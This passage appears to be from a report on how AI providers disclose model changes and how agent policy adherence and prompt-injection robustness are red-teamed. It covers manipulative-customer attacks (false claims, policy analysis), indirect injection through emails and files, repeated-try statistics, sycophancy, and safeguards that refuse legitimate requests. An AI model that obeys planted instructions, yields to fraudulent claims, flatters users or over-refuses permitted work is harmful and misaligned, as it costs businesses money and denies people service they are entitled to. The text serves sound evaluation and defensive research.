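These duties are stricter than anything the Scorecard found in public practice, but they concern only large-scale risks. The chapter names four that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. None of these covers a change that makes a refund assistant too generous. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 predated the code, but would have been a borderline case under it. Providers must also consider risks to public mental health, but OpenAI expected only subtle effects, so it could have concluded that its earlier risk assessment still held.

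The public also sees much less than the AI Office, which receives the full report, including the system prompt. The provider publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive details. Customers could therefore be unable to see how an evaluation is linked to the model being served, even if the provider has documented that link perfectly under the code.

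The code does not put a number on "materially". The Commission's guidelines do contain a numerical threshold, but it determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets this at more than one third of the original training compute, or over 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for a model trained with 10²⁵, the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. Adding a line to a system prompt uses no training compute, though the Grok episodes showed how much harm a few lines can do. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later changes always count as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

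By late 2026 the AI Office had begun to use its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and call for the EU to be able to verify evaluation results itself.

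The AI Office's right of access to models gives it a legal basis for doing so, but it may lack the staff. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that recommends at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can help by reporting suspected breaches through a dedicated channel announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

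### Why providers change models quickly or quietly

Providers have some good reasons to make changes quickly. A rule requiring a full evaluation before any change would have delayed OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt and prolonged the harm. DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus a month after V3.1, partly to fix the mixed Chinese and English and stray characters that users had reported. Keeping the old model name also lets customers' software keep working, which DeepSeek describes as backward compatibility.

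Secrecy is easiest to defend when a change closes a security hole. If a provider announces which jailbreak its new filter blocks, attackers learn what to try on other companies' models, or on hosts that have not yet installed the fix. The European code lets providers remove details from public summaries if publication would weaken a safeguard.

This justifies withholding the details of a filter change, but seldom justifies withholding the fact that it happened. A provider could publish the date and the affected component immediately and explain the fix later. A dated notice would be enough for a customer to rerun its own tests. The code has a similar compromise for vulnerabilities found by outside evaluators. A provider can normally delay publication of these findings by no more than 30 business days.

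### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in replies to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
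| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or computation budget | Disclose it in a log within a fixed time |

The component trigger fills the clearest gap in the present rules. If the rule had extended to products like Claude Code, it would have covered the lower reasoning effort and the instruction to write less, two of the three changes behind the 2026 complaints about that product. It might also have helped users trace the server faults of 2025 by giving them the date of the load-balancing change, although Anthropic was slow to connect that change to the faults.

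Such a log could become too long to be useful, because providers change server configurations often and most changes probably do not matter to customers. The log would need to distinguish changes such as a new safety filter from changes such as a replaced machine.

The other two triggers need thresholds, and the paper gives no numbers. Sampling variance limits how low they can be. Suppose a shift of two percentage points in the refusal rate on the earlier 200-item test required a new evaluation. An unchanged system would cross that threshold about 25% of the time with one run per item before and after, and about once in 4,000 comparisons with ten. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify the number of runs as well as the size of the shift.

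Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could tune their models to the official test set while behaviour gets worse elsewhere. A provider could use any known test as a training reward, as OpenAI did with its sycophancy score. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. Either measure would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

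If the April test uses different questions from the March test, the comparison is less precise because the results can no longer be paired by question. The tester can avoid this by running the new questions on both the old and new versions of the model, but only if the provider keeps the old version available, as Replicate does.

Someone also has to decide which behaviours to test. Testing with a set of harmful requests, for example, would not have revealed the flattery in GPT-4o. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the proposal because of the extra cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they do not claim the risks are the same.

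### Terms of service that restrict testing

Outside testing could compensate for weak disclosure, but Abraham and Bucknall conclude that six of the nine companies restrict it in their terms of service. Cohere, which did well on the Scorecard, explicitly prohibits benchmarking, as does Together AI, one of the hosts. The other five companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly cover benchmarking.

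Counting both kinds of clause as a restriction probably overstates the obstacle, because a university that measures refusals is not building a rival model, and independent researchers regularly publish tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The bigger concern is that a company can choose when to enforce the clauses. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and that press coverage named benchmarking among the concerns. Those two companies are direct competitors, but an academic who depends on the same API might still hesitate to publish an unwelcome result.

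Signatories of the European code promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided that the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. But providers set the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and the promises concern the same large-scale risks as the rest of the chapter.

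Abraham and Bucknall want a broader legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, notify the provider within a set period and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude a paid auditor or a retailer comparing models for its refund assistant.

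## An airline service agent against manipulative customers

A provider's published evaluations can't show whether a refund assistant follows the rules of the retailer that uses it. Researchers call following such rules policy adherence. Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the company Sierra introduced the best-known test of it in *τ-bench* (2024).

The agent under test receives a written policy, a customer to talk to, and tools that read and change a database of bookings or orders. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions about what to ask for. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state, which reveals a forbidden refund without a judge having to interpret the agent's wording. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that the agent must also have told the customer whatever the task requires. There are 50 airline tasks and 115 retail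 tasks.

The scoring depends on a correct answer key. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version with only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that contradicted the policy, for example by including cancellations that the policy forbids.

The customers in τ-bench also don't try to manipulate the agent. Models that play customers tend to be too cooperative, a fault that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". An agent that does well with such customers could still give in to one who lies.

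### Turning service tasks into violation tests

In June 2025, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM adapted τ-bench to test service agents against manipulative customers. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* presents τ-break, a set of 50 tasks in which the customer wants something the agent's policy forbids, and CRAFT, a system that plays the manipulative customer.

For the airline tasks, they needed to know which forbidden actions a customer might obtain. They ran GPT-4o on all 50 original tasks with instructions to fulfil every request regardless of the policy, then removed the actions that the answer key allowed:

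$$\Delta A = A_{\text{free}} \setminus A_{\text{gold}}$$

Here $A_{\text{free}}$ is the set of actions the unrestricted agent took and $A_{\text{gold}}$ is the set in the answer key. The researchers checked the remaining actions by hand for real violations, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket or adding insurance after the purchase, and found them in 20 tasks. The method depends on the answer key, so if a key wrongly included a forbidden cancellation, the subtraction would hide that violation.

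Most of the retail requests were legitimate, so the researchers added a rule that the agent must ask for a secret token and verify it with a new tool before any sensitive action. The tool always returned "invalid", so any change to an order broke the rule. This produced 30 retail tests, on which an agent that refused every customer would get a perfect score.

The researchers also changed what counts as success. In τ-bench, an agent fails if it leaves the database in the wrong state for any reason, whereas an attack in τ-break succeeds only if the agent carries out the specific forbidden action the customer wanted. If a customer tries to cancel a non-refundable ticket and the agent attempts the cancellation with the wrong booking number, the attack doesn't count as successful, because the customer has gained nothing from the agent's mistake. This is the right measure of losses from fraud,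 but it misses an agent that only promises a forbidden refund, which could still cause a dispute.

CRAFT gives its customer the full policy and divides the work among several models. One finds the passages relevant to the request. Others work out which false claim would make the request look permissible and which true facts the customer should leave out. The model that talks to the agent then adapts to its replies. Airline customers can often read the fare rules, so giving the customer the policy is realistic here, but a company's internal rules may be harder to obtain.

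### At least one success, or success every time

Nakash and colleagues ran each attack four times and reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. Yao and colleagues had introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. If a tester makes $n$ runs of a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

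The fraction in the first formula is the chance that $k$ runs, picked at random from the $n$, contain no success. If an attack works in one run out of four, its pass@1 is 25%, its pass@2 is 50% and its pass@4 is 100%. The tester averages these values over all tasks.

Customer service agents should be measured by pass^k, the probability that all k independent runs succeed, because each customer needs their own request handled correctly. If an agent handles a legitimate booking change correctly in 90% of runs, there is a 99.99% chance that at least one of four customers gets the right result, but only a 66% chance that all four do.

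For attacks, pass@k is the more useful measure because a fraudster may need only one success. If each attack has a 10% chance of working, at least one of four succeeds 34% of the time, and the agent resists all four the other 66%. Whether a high pass@k is desirable depends on what counts as success, since it helps a programmer who can pick the best of several solutions but means an airline is likely to lose money to fraud.

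### What planning added

The table gives the attack success rates with GPT-4o playing the customer. The "any of four" columns are pass@4, and the others are pass@1, the rate for a single run.

| Agent | Airline, no planning | Airline, CRAFT | Airline, CRAFT, any of four | Retail, CRAFT | Retail, CRAFT, any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.3% | 71.3% | 80.0% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
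| Llama 3.3 | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 85.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 52.5% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

(For Qwen2.5 without planning, the paper's main table prints 58.8%, but two others have 52.5%.)

All five agents are models from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The comparisons between kinds of customer are more likely to remain useful.

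A customer who simply asked GPT-4o for something forbidden got it 42.5% of the time. CRAFT raised this to 70.0%. Emotional pressure worked 50.0% of the time, and a generic jailbreak prompt, which tells the model to play a character without rules, worked only 35.0% of the time. Nakash and colleagues observed that an agent which notices bad intent usually refuses firmly from then on. A jailbreak prompt makes that intent obvious in a way that a false but plausible claim about a booking does not. A company that tested its refund assistant only with well-known jailbreaks could therefore greatly underestimate its risk.

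CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o fell to 46.6% without the false claims and to 55.0% without the analysis of the policy. Removing the advice on what to conceal reduced it only to 67.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The model that plays the customer also affects the result. Against the same GPT-4o agent, CRAFT succeeded 70.0% of the time with GPT-4o as the customer and 42.5% with GPT-4o-mini. A stronger attacker may therefore exceed a published attack success rate even if the agent hasn't changed.

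The retail rule was much simpler, and the agents broke it less often. Nakash and colleagues highlight a range of 6.7% to 46.7%, which is the chance that at least one of four attacks succeeds. In a single run, attacks succeeded 2.5% to 31.7% of the time. Even so, an agent that changes an order after a tool has reported an invalid token, or without using the tool at all, has made a mistake that ordinary software could prevent.

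### How precise is 70%?

The 70.0% comes from 20 tasks with four runs each. If all 80 runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3/80), or 5.1 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points. If the four runs of a task always agreed, the sample would in effect be 20 observations, and the margin would be about 20 points.

The published pass@2 shows where between these extremes the truth lies. If every task had the same 70% success rate, two independent attempts would include at least one success 91% of the time. The actual figure was 79.2%, so the attack nearly always worked on some tasks and rarely on others. On average, two runs of a task both failed with probability 0.208, compared with 0.09 if all the tasks were alike. The difference, 0.118, estimates the variance between tasks, and 0.092 remains for the variance within them. The formula from the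 section on refusals then gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.118 + 0.092/4}{20}} \approx 0.084$$

The 95% margin is therefore about 16 points, and the true rate for tasks like these could be anywhere from about 54% to 86%. This range is approximate because such intervals are unreliable with only 20 tasks.

The same calculation for the customer without a plan gives a standard error of about 9 points. If the two results came from different tasks, the margin on their difference would be about 24 points. The measured difference is 27.5 points, and both customers attempted the same 20 tasks, which probably makes the comparison more precise. Planning therefore probably does help the customer against GPT-4o. For DeepSeek-V3, planning added one success in 80 runs, which is no evidence of an effect.

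The results varied by task. In three of the 20 tasks, all four attacks on GPT-4o failed. A company that found a similar pattern in its own test could identify the rules its agent broke and add extra checks for them.

### Custom rules over several turns

An airline agent can lose the airline money through its tools, but many companies use assistants that only talk. In *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (2025), Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia tested such assistants on 300 invented company policies in 30 industries. One policy forbids a school's assistant to edit students' essays. A filter for generally harmful content would not help, because the one they tried classified nearly all the forbidden requests as safe.

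They took 1,100 prohibitions from the policies that a judge could check from the conversation alone, and tested them in three ways. The model faced a single forbidden request, a forbidden request after a few permitted ones, or an attacker that planned its approach and adapted it over up to seven turns.

| Model | One request | After permitted requests | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
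| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |

Varshney and colleagues conclude that models which follow a policy in single replies often fail over several turns. The number of turns does not seem to be the main cause, because a few harmless exchanges made no difference for most of the models (middle column). Violations by these models became common only when someone was steering the conversation.

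The planned attack also had more chances to succeed, because the researchers tried up to five strategies against each rule and counted the rule as broken if any of them worked. If the strategies were independent and equally effective, GPT-4o's 25.1% would correspond to about 5.6% per strategy and Qwen3 8B's 84.4% to about 31%. The real averages must be somewhat higher, because some rules are easier to break than others. The per-strategy rates are still far above the single-request rates.

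Unlike the τ-break results, these depend on a model as judge. GPT-4.1 labelled the replies and had also written the policies. On a small sample of GPT-4o's conversations, GPT-4.1's labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (kappa 0.51), who agreed better with each other (0.73). The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the large difference between ordinary and adversarial conversations.

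### Reminding, checking and guiding the agent

The simplest defence is to remind the agent of its policy. When Nakash and colleagues inserted the full policy before each of GPT-4o's replies, CRAFT's success rate fell from 70.0% to 52.5%. Inserting only the relevant passages reduced it to 36.2%. Telling the agent that the policy outranks the customer's wishes was less effective, at 57.5%. The relevant passages helped some agents much more than others. Averaged over the five models, the chance that at least one of four attacks succeeded fell only from 85% to 76%.

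Two systems from 2026 use a separate model to supervise the agent. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a verifier that checks every action that would change an account, but not actions that only read the database. The verifier reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool being used, then either allows the action or blocks it and explains what is missing. For example, it might block a flight booking because the agent still has to offer insurance and get the customer's confirmation.

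*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) presents the same researchers' second system, which intervenes earlier. It converts the policy into a chart of steps in advance. Each time the customer writes, the verifier identifies the step each request has reached and gives the agent its next action. It takes the customer's choices and consent from the conversation, but accepts facts about eligibility only when a tool has confirmed them. A customer's false claim to have bought insurance should therefore fail.

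They tested both systems against CRAFT on the 20 airline tasks, again with four runs per task and GPT-5.4 as the agent. The attack success rate per run was 0.200 with no safeguard, 0.125 with PolicyGuard and 0.087 with PolicyGuide, or about 16, 10 and 7 successful attacks in 80 runs.

The difference between 16 and 7 would be only borderline evidence even if all 80 runs were independent, and the difference between 10 and 7 could easily be chance. Kang and colleagues write that PolicyGuide prevented 91.3% of the attacks, but 80% failed without it, so it would be fairer to say that it cut the number of successful attacks by a little over half. The drop from 70% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5.4 is large enough to suggest real progress, though how much is uncertain because CRAFT's success depends so much on the model playing the customer.

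PolicyGuide stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message and lets further attempts through until the customer writes again. When the researchers forced the agent to retry a blocked change at 13 saved points, all 13 retries went through. The system therefore relies on the agent to heed the first block. For a rule as clear as the retail token check, a company would do better to have its software refuse the change every time. PolicyGuide also increased the average time for a simulated airline conversation from 36 seconds to about three and a half minutes, and added about 40 cents to its cost.

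### The cost of strictness

An agent that refuses everything would defeat every CRAFT attack, so a test of a safeguard must also include customers who are entitled to what they ask for. Kang and colleagues used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent must refuse in 24 of them and make a permitted change in the other 26. The table shows the number of tasks on which the agent was right in all four runs (pass^4). ToolGuard, an older system, uses fixed program code to check the details of each proposed action without reading the conversation.

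| Agent | Safeguard | Forbidden requests (24) | Legitimate requests (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuide | 22 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuide | 24 | 15 |

With ToolGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused one more request but reliably handled eight fewer legitimate ones. An airline that looked only at refusals would have counted this as an improvement. Neither PolicyGuard nor PolicyGuide reduced the number of legitimate requests handled reliably, and PolicyGuide increased it for GPT-5.4. But even with PolicyGuide, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 17 of the 26 legitimate tasks, so its customers would have more trouble with ordinary mistakes than with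 excessive caution.

Whether a change is permitted often depends on what the customer has said. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on an earlier database lookup. When they hid the conversation from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, all 104 runs of legitimate tasks failed, because the verifier had no record of the customer agreeing to anything. The share of forbidden requests it handled correctly rose slightly, from 95.8% to 99.0%.

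Reading the conversation also exposes the verifier to the customer's lies. When the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the number of forbidden requests that GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard refused in all four runs fell from 24 to 21. Without a safeguard, the number was 18 whether or not the customer made the claim.

Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, combine security and service in one score. They pair each attack on a retail agent with related legitimate requests, which the agent handles in separate conversations:

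$$\text{PST} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} r_s\,c_s$$

PST stands for paired selective trustworthiness. For each attack $s$ in the set $S$, $r_s$ is 1 if the agent explicitly refused the forbidden request and handled the rest of the conversation safely, and $c_s$ is the share of the paired legitimate requests that it completed. An agent that resists 70% of attacks and completes 90% of the legitimate requests paired with each attack scores 63% (0.7 × 0.9), while one that refuses every request scores zero.

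The ranking of the two older safeguards reversed on this test. PolicyGuard reduced failures under attack by an average of 9.4 points, compared with 8.4 for ToolGuard, but it raised the combined score by only 2.0 points, compared with 8.6 for ToolGuard. For Claude Opus 4.8, PolicyGuard lowered the combined score from 66.4% to 63.7%. The researchers had written ToolGuard's checks for their own retail policy, and the checks could use the database and earlier lookups, so they probably fitted the tasks better than the airline version did. A company therefore can't assume that the less strict safeguard in someone else's test will also be less strict with its own rules.

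### Customers who cannot see the policy

Unlike the attackers in CRAFT, those in TACT-Bench don't know the agent's policy, but they have a cover story and a list of tactics to try as the agent resists. Without a safeguard, failure rates ranged from 28.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48.4% for Mistral Large 3, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.0%. When the attacker had the same goal but no prepared tactics, the range was 11.8% to 28.8%. Keeping a policy secret therefore offers limited protection, even with models from 2026.

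These rates aren't comparable with CRAFT's, because they also include conversations in which the agent resisted the attack but then failed to complete a legitimate alternative. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) defines failure even more broadly. Its banking agents must refuse the fraudulent caller, recognise the warning signs and, if they pass the case to a person, give the correct reason. Four agents met these requirements on 49% to 65% of 107 tasks, but some failures may not have lost any money. Each agent attempted each task only once, so every rate has a margin of error of about 9 points.

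Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested attackers who first make an unrelated legitimate request, such as adding someone who may collect an order. The average failure rate rose from 39.3% to 56.3%. Longer conversations alone don't seem to explain the increase. For the two models they checked, splitting an attack over more messages made the conversation about as long but produced a failure rate of 39.9%, compared with 57.2% after the legitimate request. Repeating the policy just before the attack did not help. A test in which every conversation opens with the forbidden request would miss this weakness, so some test customers should ask for something ordinary first.

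These attackers are all language models, and in several TACT-Bench runs the model playing the customer refused to manipulate the agent. The researchers discarded those runs. If the refusals mostly involved the nastiest tactics, the remaining attacks were milder than intended. A company can check its simulated customers against real people by copying the design of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), in which people took over the customer's role while the agent, tasks and scoring stayed the same. The company's fraud and customer-service staff would be good choices for that role, since they know what dishonest customers try.

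## When the attacker may try again: hijacking tests and public competitions

The customers in CRAFT and TACT-Bench manipulate the agent by talking to it. Other attackers plant instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. A refund assistant that reads emailed receipts could face both threats.

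Attackers can try again after a failure and learn from it. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states how many attempts the attackers had and whether they developed their attacks for the model being tested.

### From 11% to 81% on the same model

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured both effects in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack messaging and online banking. In each scenario, the agent is given a legitimate task by the user and comes across planted instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

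The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the model was clearly better than its predecessor at resisting known attacks. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks the red-teamers had held back, so its success can't come from tailoring the attack to the particular tasks in the test. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, for which the team had not designed them.

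To measure the effect of repetition, CAISI tried each attack 25 times on five planted tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% for a single try and rose to 80% when only one of the 25 tries had to succeed. CAISI warns that such averages don't show differences in severity. Running the malicious program succeeded often and was very damaging, while stealing a user's files succeeded less often but would still be serious.

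A fifth of the attacks failed on all 25 tries. If every attack had the same 57% chance on each independent try, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. An attack with a 10% chance per try fails 25 times in a row only 7% of the time, so most of that fifth probably had chances well below 10%, or no chance at all.

### Why a single-try average cannot be converted

Let $p_i$ be the chance that one try succeeds in scenario $i$, and let there be $m$ scenarios. If the tries are independent, the average chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

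$$R_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

This depends on every $p_i$ and not just on their average. The four invented agents below all have an average single-try rate of 10%:

| How often attacks succeed | 1 try | 10 tries | 25 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every scenario | 10% | 65% | 93% | 100% |
| 20% in half the scenarios, never in the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
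| 91% in a tenth of the scenarios, 1% in the rest | 10% | 19% | 30% | 88% |
| Always in a tenth of the scenarios, never in the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For a given average success rate, repeated tries hijack the most scenarios when all scenarios are equally weak. If the same number of successes is concentrated in fewer scenarios, the total is lower, because extra tries are wasted on scenarios that have already been hijacked. An average success rate of 10% per try is therefore compatible with anything from 10% to 93% of scenarios being hijacked within 25 tries.

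A measurement at 25 tries doesn't show the risk at 200 either. The agent in the second row does worse than the one in the third at 25 tries, but better at 200.

Published results show the same unevenness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, including tests of an agent operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic's July 2026 card gives similar results for Claude Opus 5 and a benchmark comparison that includes GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column of the table shows what the single-try rate would imply if all scenarios were equally weak.

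| Model and test | One try | Several tries | If equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 7.1% in 200 | 66% |

For Opus 4.5, the simple formula is nearly right at 10 tries and badly wrong at 100. The last row, for Opus 5, is the most extreme. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario out of 14. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, and none of the 200 attempts in each of the other 13 succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate in each of those 13 could still be as high as 1.5%.

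The many-try figures are imprecise because they come from so few scenarios. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios. If this test did too, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 52% to 92%.

The number of tries can affect which setting looks safer. In the July computer-use tests, attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts with extended thinking and 6.21% without it. But at least one attack succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios with thinking, compared with 9 without. Thinking therefore looked slightly less safe against an attacker with one try and slightly safer against one with 200, though both differences could be due to chance.

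### Two public competitions

A few specialists can develop only a limited number of attacks, so Gray Swan recruits the public. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition that the company ran with UK AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. Participants, who could not see the models' names, had to make an agent break its own rules in one of 44 scenarios. For example, a medical clerk's assistant must not reveal another patient's records, and a sales agent must not charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin.

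The attackers succeeded more than 62,000 times, and repeatedly got every model to commit every kind of violation they were asked to cause. Their successes were 3.4% of all attempts. The published average success rate is 12.7% because it is measured per user session, and a session can contain several attempts.

Attacks through content that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in direct conversation. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% and 4.2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, which failed rarely under direct attack and more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. A company that tests its refund assistant only with simulated customers may therefore miss the kind of attack more likely to succeed.

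Claude models resisted attacks best in the competition. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, perhaps because participants had already had weeks of practice. Some of the counted successes were doubtful. In one case, the automatic judge counted a violation of a rule against writing in French, although the agent's reply was a single French word repeated 100 times.

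Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark called ART and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per target, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of targets. With ten attacks, the figure was close to 100% for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also broke their rules, although neither had been in the competition.

"Ten tries" means something different here from CAISI's "25 tries". CAISI repeated each attack, so any gain came from random variation in the agent's behaviour. In ART, further tries use different attacks, and the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which left little random variation. Curves of success against number of attempts are comparable only if the attempts are of the same kind.

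*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. All the attacks came through content the agent read, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

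The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded was much higher. Attacks succeeded in all 37 scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 against Opus 4.5, which faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario. Successes also accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so participants were far from finding all the attacks that work.

The published error margins are too narrow. For agents that use tools, the attack success rate is 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That width is about what 90,000 independent attempts would give, but these attempts weren't independent, because participants reused their own successful ideas and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Another group of participants could easily have produced a rate outside that interval.

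### Attacks that transfer, and attacks that fail the second time

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken the most robust model, Opus 4.5, succeeded on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results from the 2025 competition had shown a similar asymmetry, and had also shown that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses.

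A tester who collects attacks by breaking a cheap open model will therefore probably underestimate the risk to a stronger one. Public attack sets can have the same bias. To limit misuse, the researchers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models they tested. A company that ran only those attacks against one of the same closed models would get a success rate near zero, because the researchers had chosen attacks that failed on it.

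An attack often failed when the researchers repeated it, even on the model it had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, the rerun success rate was at least 50%, about the same as for several of the weaker models. A company checking a fix should therefore rerun the attack several times. If the attack worked half the time before the fix and the fix did nothing, five reruns would all fail only about 3% of the time.

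### Why a fixed set of attacks ages

Anthropic no longer reports results on ART. According to its July card, Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Part of that improvement is probably real. But developers can train against attacks once they are known, and Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks that broke its own models in the second competition. We therefore can't tell from a good score on old attacks whether a model resists attacks in general or only those particular ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing because real adversaries adapt to each new target and defence.

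Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how large the effect can be. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade to hijack coding agents. The card reports results for an earlier version of Shade and a stronger one trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 scenarios. The figures below are for models with extended thinking and without the extra filters that look for planted instructions.

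| Model | Earlier attacker, attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
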